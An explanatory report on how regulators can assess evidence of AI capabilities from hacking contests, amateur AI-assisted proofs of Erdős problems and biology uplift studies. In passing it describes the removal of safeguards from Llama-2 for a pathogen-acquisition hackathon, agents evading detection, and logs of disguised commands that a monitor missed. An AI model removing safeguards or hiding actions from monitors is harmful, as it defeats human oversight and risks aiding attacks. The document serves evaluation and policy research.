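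An AI's percentile depends even more on who enters the contest than on which entrants are counted. In the same month, Anthropic's agent placed in the top 3% (297th of 10,460 teams) in picoCTF, a contest aimed at high-school students. In April it entered PlaidCTF and the qualifying round for DEF CON's contest, two of the hardest events, and solved no puzzles in either. Percentiles from different contests therefore cannot be compared unless the entrants and puzzles are similar.

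### Puzzles and real targets

The puzzles Palisade chose for "AI vs. Humans" were all in cryptography or reverse engineering (working out how a program operates), and entrants could solve them on their own computers. This made it easier for AI teams to take part, but it also removed much of what makes real hacking difficult. The agents did not have to find a way through a network or avoid detection, and every puzzle was guaranteed to have a solution.

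CAI's other results show how much this can matter. On Hack The Box's practice site, it beat the fastest human on 15 of 18 single puzzles but on only one of 11 "machines", which are complete computers that an attacker has to take over in several steps. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues concluded that the machines were the more realistic test, partly because people compete much harder on them.

Palisade both organised the contest and competed in it, which is another reason for care. It selected the puzzles, tuned their difficulty to one of its own agents and entered two of the seven competitors. It also had an interest in a striking result, since it was proposing more contests of this kind. But three of the other five agents solved 19 puzzles, and Hack The Box supplied the puzzles and much of the data. Palisade's role therefore probably did not create the main finding, though its choice of puzzles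 made high scores easier.

A more serious doubt is how much humans helped. Petrov and Volkov describe the entrants as "fully autonomous", but CAI's developers describe their own setup as "mostly autonomous", with minimal human supervision. Someone might have just restarted a frozen program, or might have given a hint that solved the hardest puzzle, and only the complete logs could show which.

### How long a task could the agents do?

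Petrov and Volkov also used "Cyber Apocalypse" to estimate the agents' time horizon at a success rate of 50%, following METR's method. They put it at about one hour. They measured human solving time as Hack The Box does, using the median time between participants first opening a puzzle and submitting its flag. The estimate stayed at a similar order of magnitude when they changed the definition of an expert from a small group of top teams to a much larger share of the field.

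They write in their abstract that AI agents can "reliably" solve such puzzles, which is a strong word for a 50% success rate. The human times are also rough, because the clock keeps running while people eat, sleep or work on something else. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report an extreme case from the practice site, where CAI solved a "very easy" puzzle almost 22,000 times faster than the fastest human. That person's recorded time was nearly five days, presumably most of it spent on other things. Such errors make the AI's horizon look longer than it is. Teams that never found the flag cause an error in the other direction. They have no finishing time, so a hard puzzle may look quicker than it would be for a typical team.

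AISI reached a similar figure using experts' estimates of how long its own hacking tasks would take a person. By that measure, AI's time horizon rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The agreement makes Palisade's estimate more credible, at least as an order of magnitude.

### When the human teams are using AI too

A comparison with humans is valid only if the humans work without AI. Petrov and Volkov do not report any check on whether the human teams of March 2025 had used AI. Since then, the problem has become much worse. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, studied how contests have changed, using published tests, their own experience as players, online discussions and three interviews. Three people cannot represent the whole community, but the researchers also describe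 events that are hard to dismiss. The organisers of one online contest, which allowed limited AI help but banned fully automated solving, disqualified about a hundred teams after it ended.

Secret AI use by contestants makes AI look weaker in the rankings than it is. If 40% of the field secretly switches to better agents, an agent that would beat 90% of unaided teams will beat only 54% of the field. Secret use also lowers estimates of AI's time horizon. A puzzle that takes an unaided person an hour might take an AI-assisted one ten minutes, and a researcher using contest times would record it as a ten-minute task. Secret use doesn't affect the number of puzzles the agent solves, which is a good reason to prefer that number to a rank.

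Records from picoCTF, a hacking contest run by Carnegie Mellon University, suggest that a human baseline can disappear quickly. In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) analysed six years of the contest. Between 2021 and 2025, the teams ranked sixth to fiftieth solved between 71% and 92% of the hard puzzles each year. In 2026, teams in those ranks solved all of them, and the top 50 teams finished with identical scores. Across the whole field, the success rate on hard puzzles rose from 5–7% to more than 18%. Kearns and colleagues consider AI the most plausible main cause, but their records do not show which tools people used.

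Asking teams to declare their AI use has not solved the problem. KalmarCTF gave teams that declared little or no AI use a separate scoreboard, but one without prizes. Someone who helped run another contest wrote on sylvie.fyi that many players thought it had become impossible to place well in one major 2026 qualifier without some use of AI. Enforcement works better in person. Several national finals have banned AI and had proctors walk around the room. Even then, one competitor in a UK final reached an AI feature through a search tool on a locked-down laptop, and the organisers caught it only by inspecting network traffic.

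Organisers can also measure AI use instead of trying to prevent it. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, held a 24-hour contest on a university campus with 17 new puzzles. They gave 41 of the 95 participants an AI assistant that logged every exchange, and also ran 12 combinations of scaffold and model on the same puzzles without human help. The best combination would have come second, at a cost of about $96. Judging by the logs, people's vague prompts often held the model back, which may be why this combination beat most of the participants who had AI assistance. Second place slightly overstates the AI's performance, since it is the best of 12 attempts, and the logs do not cover the 54 participants who stayed out of the study. But this design gives a much clearer picture than Palisade's of the people the AI was competing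 against.

### AI hacking in late 2026

Contest puzzles have become much less useful for measuring the best AI systems. CAI's developers argued in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) that this type of contest was "a solved game" for well-built agents, after CAI won $50,000 in the Neurogrid contest that November. That was an exaggeration at the time, because a human team solved all 36 puzzles at Neurogrid while the best AI team solved 32, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*.

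By spring 2026 the claim was closer to the truth. Macaulay and colleagues report that the winners of one contest, Insomni'hack, solved 27 of 30 puzzles with AI. Of the other three, one used a file of about eight gigabytes that the organisers had to hand out physically, another was a video game on a real console, and the third required players to manipulate the organisers in person. In June, the head of an industry body told the US Congress that one model had completed every task in CyBench, a widely used hacking test, and that many public tests were nearly too easy to show further progress (Meserole 2026, in *The AI Security Landscape*).

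Harder tests now give more information. One is AISI's hardened network, which both of OpenAI's Astra models broke into. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved all of the company's isolated tasks in attacking simulated networks and exploiting software flaws, but only 52% of those in evading detection. It also found that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two testers may mean different things by "hardened", but Irregular's results show that a model can score perfectly on tests of separate hacking skills and still fail against a well-protected target.

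### What a regulator could conclude

If Palisade had sent its results to a regulator in April 2025, the regulator could have accepted that AI agents had solved the puzzles, because Hack The Box had checked the flags and Palisade had published the data. It could also have asked a tester to rerun CAI, since the code was public. This evidence would have justified asking every major developer whether its own hacking tests used equally good scaffolds, and what the results were. If a company's published estimate was much lower than the contest suggested, a formal test on a realistic network would have been a sensible next step.

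The regulator could not have concluded from the contests that any model had reached a dangerous threshold. OpenAI's "Critical" rating, for example, concerns attacks on "hardened real-world critical systems", and nobody in the contests attacked one. The regulator also could not have used the scores to rank the underlying models, because each score reflected both a model and its scaffold, and possibly a person's help. The agents' failures would not have been a good reason to feel reassured either.

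A law should also avoid thresholds such as "outperforms 90% of human entrants", because they depend on who registers. CAI narrowly missed that threshold in "Cyber Apocalypse", where it placed in the top 10.6% of registered teams. If another 4,000 teams had signed up and done nothing, it would have placed in the top 7.1% and met the threshold without solving another puzzle. A threshold based on particular tasks, such as taking over a specified type of network without human help, would avoid this problem.

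Regulators who want to rely on future contests could agree with the organisers beforehand that teams entering AI agents will submit complete logs and declare any human help, and that the organisers will hold back a few new puzzles. After the contest, an independent tester would run the winning agent on those puzzles without its team's help, which might take an afternoon for an agent as fast as CAI. If the agent did about as well as it had in the contest, the regulator could be fairly confident that the ability was the agent's own.

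## Amateurs who solve open mathematics problems with AI

Anyone with the skill can check a complete proof step by step, even for an open mathematics problem with no known solution to compare it against, and computers can now do this too. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who submits it, so an undergraduate's proof can count for as much as a company's.

Most of the examples involve problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996 and left thousands of them, some with cash prizes. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a public website where anyone can comment. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the site listed 565 problems as solved and 652 as open by August 2026.

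### Two false claims

In October 2025, the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, used ChatGPT to search for forgotten solutions. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that they found solutions to ten problems and partial solutions to 11 more. Sellke wrote that the ten had been "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems, as quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

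Bloom corrected Weil on X, calling the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) recounts that "open" on Bloom's website meant only that he did not know of a paper containing a solution. GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil deleted the post. Finding papers that a specialist had missed is a real ability, but it is not the ability Weil had announced.

Two amateurs, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, soon made the same mistake. Barreto was a Cambridge undergraduate, and Price had left college after studying some mathematics. They had been giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for problem 333, believing it was the first problem that an AI had solved by itself. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the error, his second of this kind,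 and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully. Published papers settled both cases, regardless of Weil's position or Barreto's lack of one.

### New proofs from public models

In January, Barreto and Price solved problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), by the software engineer Nat Sothanaphan, gives the dates. On 4 January, Barreto announced a proof based on an argument from GPT-5.2 Pro. Aristotle, an AI tool from the start-up Harmonic, had rewritten the argument in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. But the website had stated the problem vaguely, and Barreto had solved only one reading of it. Forum members worked out which version Erdős had probably intended. Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument to that version, and Aristotle produced a formal proof of it on 6 January.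 Nobody has found an earlier solution.

Later that month Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 281. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the solution "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Earlier proofs might have influenced the model, but Tao found its argument "rather different" from them.

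Price's best-known result, from April, is a solution to Problem 1196, which concerns primitive sets. In these sets, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}, no number divides another. Each set has a score, the sum of 1/(*a* log *a*) over every number *a* in it. Erdős guessed that the highest possible score falls to one as the numbers in the set grow larger. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University, who proved a related conjecture in 2022, had tried to solve the problem and failed. Price gave it to GPT-5.4 Pro without knowing its history. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* reports that the model used a formula that was familiar in related fields but that nobody had applied to this kind of question. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who had been unimpressed by earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems, told Nature that this one was "reasonably interesting".

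Bloom was surprised that hobbyists and undergraduates using public models had produced most of the new results, even though companies had stronger models. The companies then caught up. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. On 1 August, the company published ten more results, all with Lean proofs, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). In October, it released 722 papers on 372 problems.

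### What a proof checker guarantees

A Lean user writes out a theorem and its proof in full detail. A small program called the kernel then checks whether every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Tao (2026) writes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that the correctness of such a proof "no longer depends on the reputation or the diligence of its author".

A dishonest or careless sender can still produce a file that only appears to pass. The file might assume the result as an extra axiom, redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial, or turn off the kernel's checks. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* describes a checker called Comparator that blocks all three. It starts from a trusted copy of the theorem, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and replays the whole proof through the kernel. A regulator should therefore run the check itself rather than rely on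 the sender's report that the proof passed.

Suppose only 5% of the proofs amateurs submit are sound, and the checker passes all of those and one in 10,000 of the others. More than 99% of the proofs that pass would then be sound. On average, 1,000 unsound proofs would produce only 0.1 false passes, so having many mistaken testers does little harm.

Without a checker, people have to read every proposed solution. *LeanMarathon* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind ran an AI system on 700 problems in a study published in January, and that only 6.5% of the 200 candidate solutions people graded were "meaningfully correct". First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished problems, needed 30 expert referees for 39 submissions. Bloom complains about AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that "no human is going to read".

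Regulators should still accept sound work that is not in Lean, because formalising a proof can be harder than finding it. In the *LeanMarathon* study, Aristotle ran for tens of hours without formalising either paper. The study's own system formalised both, using 3,988 lines for problem 1196.

A valid proof may also prove the wrong thing. Problem 123 on Bloom's site concerns any three whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* of at least 1, no two of which share a factor greater than 1. The question is whether every large enough number is a sum of distinct products of their powers, with no product dividing another. The literal answer is no, because if all three numbers are 1, the only available product is 1. Snyder's *Star Fleet Math* gives a Lean proof for numbers greater than 1 and calls this the "intended" statement. That reading is sensible, but Lean cannot check whether it is what Erdős meant.

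This can change the number of problems an AI is credited with solving. In May a second DeepMind team reported that its agent had resolved nine of 353 Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine formal statements came from seven problems, and that the agent had unambiguously resolved only four of them. Some of the other statements covered only part of the original question or a variant of it.

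A checker can't establish whether a result is new, either. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle also produced a proof for problem 397, which turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### Whose ability was it?

A regulator who accepts a proof still has to ask how much of it came from the model. Price's work on problem 1196 is unusually good evidence of this because the chat is public. A forum thread started by pr337h4m, *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, reproduces the prompt. Price told the model not to search the internet, named the field and asked for a full proof that might need creative steps, but gave no hint about the method. The model then worked for 80 minutes.

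Price's lack of training strengthens this evidence because it makes the main idea easier to attribute to the AI. He says he does not know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets, so he is unlikely to have supplied the idea himself. If an expert such as Tao had typed a longer series of prompts, readers would have had more reason to wonder whose idea it was.

But amateurs contribute in other ways. Barreto and Price learned that GPT-5.2 made little progress on problems it identified as unsolved, so they began "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is". Price also has a fresh copy of the chatbot check each answer, and repeats this until the solution looks workable. Both methods are elicitation, and a company could automate the second in a scaffold. Problem 728 needed more outside help. Forum members identified the right question and a second AI system,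 Aristotle, wrote the formal proof, so the result shows what GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle can do together when people choose the question.

People also did important work after the model had finished. Lichtman called the raw proof for problem 1196 "quite poor" and said an expert had to work out what it meant. He and Tao then shortened it. A novice might be unable to use equally obscure instructions for something dangerous, so a model that can produce such instructions could still provide little uplift.

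The natural test of attribution is for someone else to run the same prompt on the same version of the model. The model must have no internet access, and its training data must predate the published proof, or it could copy the answer. One failed attempt would prove little. When Adamczewski and Bloom gave GPT-6 Astra repeated attempts at open problems, it solved problem 74 in all six attempts but problem 548 in only one of three. If the true success rate were one in three, three attempts would all fail about 30% of the time.

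The public can learn less about who did what from most of the papers in OpenAI's October release than from the chat of one amateur, Price. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI published prompts for only ten of its results. It also reports that 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs, but that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs. A regulator could ask the company for the missing records.

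Mathematicians want more from a proof than regulators do. Tao would treat a proof that no human can explain as incomplete even if Lean had verified it, because he wants other people to learn from it. A regulator asking whether a model has an ability can accept a proof that nobody understands.

### The missing failures

Tao has warned repeatedly that the public hears more about AI's successes than its failures. In January, Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon that people have little incentive to report failures, and that the failures they do report rarely spread. He praised two researchers, Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, for recording both kinds of outcome, and put the true success rate on Erdős problems at one or two per cent. In April, in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), he described AI's results as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".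 The new database also needs careful reading, because its website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, marks a problem "solved" whenever a model produces a claimed solution.

Bloom also objects that the problems are a poor sample. They vary hugely in difficulty, and AI solved many that mathematicians had forgotten, often by slightly modifying known techniques. For a fairer test, he chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He and Adamczewski gave five models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four models solved none.

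| Test | Problems tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 | 4 new solutions | 0.6% |
| DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 | 9 formal statements | 2.5% |
| Adamczewski and Bloom, GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 | About 234 in full | 6% |

These rates do not show a steady improvement, because the difficulty of the problems and the budgets both differ. OpenAI's figure counts only the 63% of its 372 problems that it says it solved completely. Price is not in the table because neither Scientific American nor Quanta Magazine reports how many problems he tried without success.

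When failed attempts go unreported, readers can't tell how often a model succeeds or how much each success costs. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate about $10,000 per solution for GPT-6 Astra. A low success rate is reassuring only if failures waste a lot of time or money, or are hard to recognise. A mathematician with a proof checker can discard 97 bad proofs and keep three good ones. A criminal trying to break into computers can do much the same, because a successful break-in is obvious. Someone following a model's instructions for a weapon might not discover which ones were wrong until after months of work.

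### Which dangerous abilities can a regulator check?

None of the capability thresholds described earlier is about mathematics. The closest is automated AI research, and solving an Erdős problem is only indirect evidence of that. As Adamczewski and Bloom point out, their test measures whether a model can solve problems, not whether it can find good ones, which is often the harder part of research. A regulator could be certain that Price's proof was valid and still have little reason to think GPT-5.4 Pro had crossed a threshold.

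The October 2025 mistake also shows why the wording of a threshold matters. GPT-5 found old solutions rather than inventing new ones. The ability to find a forgotten recipe could meet a threshold for known chemical weapons, but it would not be enough to meet one for new weapons.

For a dangerous ability, a good check has to be both convincing and safe to carry out.

| Ability | Output to check | Is the check conclusive and safe? |
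|---|---|---|
| Breaking into networks | A secret string taken from a test machine | Yes, if the machine is isolated and the method stays private |
| Automating AI research | Code that trains a model faster | Partly. Anyone with enough computing can rerun it, but one improvement is a small part of research |
| Evading monitoring | Logs of disguised commands that the monitor missed | Partly. The prompt may have asked for the disguise |
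| Making biological or chemical weapons | Instructions or a design | No. A conclusive check could mean making the weapon |

Hacking is the closest parallel to mathematics because a working attack proves that a flaw exists, as software companies have long accepted. To test a hobbyist's claim that a model can hack, a regulator could hide a new flag (a secret string of text) on an isolated network, as hacking contests do. The hobbyist could prove the break-in by submitting the flag, without publishing the method, but the regulator should supervise the run to confirm that the model did the work.

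A claim about code-breaking would be even easier to check. If someone claimed that a model could factor the huge numbers that protect much internet traffic, a regulator could multiply two secret primes and send them the product. Only someone who could factor it, or who had access to the secret, could return the two primes. The regulator could confirm the answer in a fraction of a second without learning how the model found it.

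A model's ability to help someone make biological weapons is harder to verify than a mathematical proof. Experts can judge whether the model's instructions look right, but they may disagree or miss an error, and checking the instructions publicly could spread them. Regulators therefore have to rely on indirect tests, and the tester's methods, skill and honesty matter far more than they do for a proof.

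## Biology: a hackathon, a classroom test and a randomised trial

Testing whether an AI model helps people make biological weapons by having them make one would be too dangerous, so researchers study uplift on safer tasks. They need to know how often people succeed with the model and how often similar people succeed without it. Suppose 40% of a group complete a task with a chatbot's help. If 5% would have completed it without the chatbot, the chatbot multiplied their chances by eight. If 40% would have, it made no difference. Two informal studies from 2023 had no figure for success without the model, but people were still citing one of them in political arguments in 2025.

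### Two informal studies

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023) describes a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Students and instructors without graduate-level scientific training formed three groups of three or four. Each group had one hour to find out whether chatbots, including GPT-4, could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Nobody scored the answers, so the paper relies on the groups' own reports of what they had learned and how hard the information had been to get.

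Soice and colleagues concluded that once scientists had credibly identified agents able to cause a pandemic, chatbots would make those agents accessible to many people, including some who had never worked in a laboratory. They acknowledged that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through the whole process. They also acknowledged that the exercise was qualitative and lacked detailed records. The students had already heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics, which may have helped them ask good questions.

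Two of the same researchers also worked on a hackathon, which Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) described that autumn in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. Seventeen people, from complete novices to graduate students in biology, spent one to three hours questioning two versions of Llama-2-70B, a model whose weights Meta had published. One version still had its safeguards. Outside developers had removed them from the other for about $200, and the researchers had then trained it further on virology papers. Participants posed as openly malicious users who wanted to obtain a particular virus, and could also search the web. The researchers marked the chat logs against a private checklist of the information such a person would need.

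The standard version almost always refused, while the modified one nearly always tried to help. No participant obtained everything needed, though one came very close. The researchers then questioned the modified model and found that it could supply the information participants had missed. They concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, however good the original safeguards were. They proposed making developers who release weights liable for any resulting catastrophe and requiring them to carry insurance.

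The hackathon had a kind of comparison group, but it compared a model with safeguards to one without them. This makes it good evidence that people can remove safeguards cheaply. The researchers' own questions also showed that the model could produce the information, but a novice might not have known what to ask.

### The missing comparison

The most detailed criticism came from the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn, in *Propaganda or Science*. Neither study included people who used only the internet. The hackathon's organisers had compiled their checklist from online resources and scientific papers, so experts could evidently find the information without AI, but nobody had measured how much of it a novice could find.

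1a3orn also argued that the studies could not have produced evidence that the models were safe. That is slightly overstated, because useless answers from the chatbots would have been somewhat reassuring. But useful answers could not show whether the chatbots offered anything that a search engine did not.

The modified model had also been given extra training on virology papers, so its greater helpfulness may not have come only from removing its safeguards. After critics raised this, Gopal and colleagues revised the paper to say that the extra training had not appreciably improved the model. 1a3orn objected that the revision described no experiment to support that claim.

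Gopal and colleagues addressed the main criticism in their paper. They claimed only that chatbots made information easier to find and understand, not that people couldn't get it elsewhere, and that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior". This is plausible, but saying chatbots make it easier still implies a comparison with using the internet alone, which an internet-only group would have tested. One of the researchers later agreed online that such a group would have made the study much more rigorous. The researcher also accepted that the paper did not show that existing open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts, but still expected future ones to do so.

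In *Public Weights?*, Jeff Kaufman wanted someone to repeat the hackathon with a group that had no AI. Kaufman guessed that this group would do quite a bit worse, but a prediction market put the chance of that at 17%. Kaufman noted that even this comparison would be imperfect, because people outside a hackathon can take a class, read textbooks or pay an expert to answer questions.

### How politicians and officials used the evidence

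Sixteen days after the classroom paper appeared, US senators Edward Markey and Gary Peters wrote to the Government Accountability Office, which investigates matters for Congress, asking it to assess the harms of generative AI. They cited the paper as one of three sources for the claim that AI could help create chemical and biological weapons. That was a reasonable use of weak evidence, because requesting a study does little harm if the claim turns out to be false.

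Others cited the exercise less carefully. According to 1a3orn, a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI cited it twice while arguing that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly. One of the paper's co-authors replied in the *Propaganda or Science* comments that the criticism of its biological sources was valid. In February 2025, Senator Ted Budd's office published *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats*. The announcement said the MIT study had found that chatbots "can help people without laboratory training to develop viruses", although nobody in the exercise had entered a laboratory.

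By then the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had produced better evidence. It had randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot, and found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) cited RAND's study repeatedly in its 2024 report on open models. In the *Public Safety* chapter, the agency stated that no current model helped with these tasks beyond what the internet already offered. It concluded that there was too little evidence about the added risk to justify restricting open weights.

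The conclusion was sound, but the statement about uplift went beyond RAND's evidence, because a study of 15 teams could easily miss a real effect. The senators' offices had treated a study without a comparison group as proof of uplift, and the NTIA made the opposite mistake by treating the lack of a significant difference as proof of no uplift.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much stronger test, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked on five tasks that together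 modelled a procedure of concern to biosecurity experts. Staff taught them to work safely but gave no technical help.

This design solved several problems with the 2023 studies. Participants were randomly assigned to the two groups, so any differences in talent and motivation should have been due to chance. Firewalls blocked AI tools for the internet-only group. The AI group had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers off, so blocked answers were less likely to hide the models' usefulness. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them. Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, which was how many people completed all three core tasks.

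| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the task where AI seemed to help most | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Completed that task, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| Success on a typical task, estimated from all five | Not applicable | Not applicable | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

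A ratio above 1 favours AI. The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, but the interval is too wide to show whether AI helped or hindered. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate from 6.6% to about 1.6%, or raising it to about 17%.

The trial was imprecise because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated afterwards that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

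The other results hint at a modest benefit. The P value in the second row means that, if AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in AI's favour would appear about 6% of the time. Among regular attenders, the gap passes the usual 5% test, but the researchers compared several tasks, and one such result could easily be luck. The pooled estimate in the last row uses more of the data and gives an 86% chance that AI helped at least somewhat. But Hong and colleagues devised that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than their preregistered measure.

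On 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, the AI group also had a higher completion rate than the other group. This is weaker evidence of a real difference than the same result on 22 independent tasks would be, because a group that gets ahead early will often stay ahead at the later steps.

### Why the trial does not settle the question

By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI substantially improved novices' performance on computer-based tests, often to the level of experts or above. Both findings can be true, because a person may learn what to do without being able to do it by hand. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos can demonstrate a technique. A regulator should therefore ask which part of a dangerous project a study measured. Success on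 computer-based tests will matter more if people can hand the physical work to automated laboratories.

The trial is also weaker evidence about newer models. Most of the models it used dated from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 arrived only in the trial's final weeks. AISI's network tests showed that hacking ability can jump from one model to the next. Practical biology may improve more slowly, but a trial of old models can't show how much more slowly. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, because users will become more skilled and developers will add better tools. They published six months after the trial ended, so even a fast trial's results may cover models that companies have already replaced.

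The choice of people and tasks limits the result too. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to combine the steps into one project. AI might have helped more, or less, with the parts the trial left out. The trial also didn't test trained biologists, who would be better at spotting a model's mistakes.

### How companies judge biological thresholds

Companies have to decide about new models before such trials can finish. Anthropic doesn't specify a test for its weapons thresholds. Amazon's researchers and outside specialists tried to make such chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) thresholds measurable in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). Gupta and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier relied on expert judgement without control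 groups or preset statistical thresholds. The two companies had therefore made the same basic omission as the outsiders of 2023.

Amazon's framework requires the evaluator to define, before the study starts, who counts as a non-expert, which kinds of attack and stages of planning the study covers, and how large an improvement over public tools counts as "material". Amazon then had non-experts write attack plans, and specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

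One group planned with the model from the start. The other participants planned without it, and some returned on a second day to revise their plans with its help. The specialists sometimes rated the model's instructions as equal to an expert's, but Amazon confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, so by that standard the model did not cross the biological threshold. It might have crossed a threshold based only on the quality of its instructions.

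The first comparison is more reliable. Nobody revised a plan without the model on the second day, so any improvement that day may have come partly from extra time to think. The study also measured plans, not actions, and Amazon was evaluating its own model.

Outsiders can check such judgements only if companies describe their tests properly. STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, has 28 criteria. It asks companies to explain which danger a test concerns, how they scored it, which version and safeguards they used, how they elicited the model's abilities and how well people did on the same questions. It also asks them to state which results would change their conclusion.

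In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports gave a sample question, fully described its elicitation or stated what would disprove its conclusions. Google's report also left out human scores. Reed and colleagues added them and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest.

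Small choices in a test can also hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. On a harder version that required every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone who read only OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1. STREAM's first version does not cover uplift studies, so regulators would also need to ask how a study chose its comparison group, whether anyone in that group secretly used AI and how many people dropped out.

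### Could an open contest randomise its entrants?

An open contest could supply the comparison group that the 2023 studies lacked, and could recruit more people than most laboratories can. The organiser would register everyone first, then give AI to a randomly chosen half, with separate prizes for each half so that nobody felt cheated. Random assignment would avoid a problem with the campus hacking contest described earlier, where entrants chose whether to join the AI study and those who joined may have differed from those who stayed out.

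The number of entrants needed depends on the difficulty of the task. If 20% of people could complete it unaided, a contest would need only about 80 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 40%. Palisade's first hacking contest attracted 403 teams, which would have been more than enough. The organiser should count everyone assigned to a group, including those who give up, because otherwise a tool that makes weaker entrants quit could appear to help.

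Keeping AI away from the comparison group would be harder. Hong and colleagues controlled the laptops, phones and network, and four of the 76 people in that group still reported occasionally using AI to help them study. Organisers of an online contest would have far less control. If AI doubled the success rate from 20% to 40%, but a quarter of the comparison group secretly used it, that group's rate would rise to 25% and the measured ratio between the two groups' rates would fall from 2 to 1.6. In-person contests would reduce this problem but attract fewer people.

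A randomised trial also shows only whether AI helped the people who entered. Randomisation can't make those volunteers resemble criminals, so a regulator must still judge whether AI would help anyone dangerous. That judgement is harder in biology because a contest could not safely go beyond harmless exercises, whereas a contest on isolated computer networks could come fairly close to the real task.

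### What hobbyists should not test or publish

A hobbyist should not try to obtain a dangerous biological agent, carry out a model's instructions for making one or recruit others to do so. Hong and colleagues had a biosafety laboratory, ethics board approval and advisers who reviewed the risks of publication. Someone working at home has none of these. Even questioning a model can be risky if the model produces a usable plan and the hobbyist stores or shares it.

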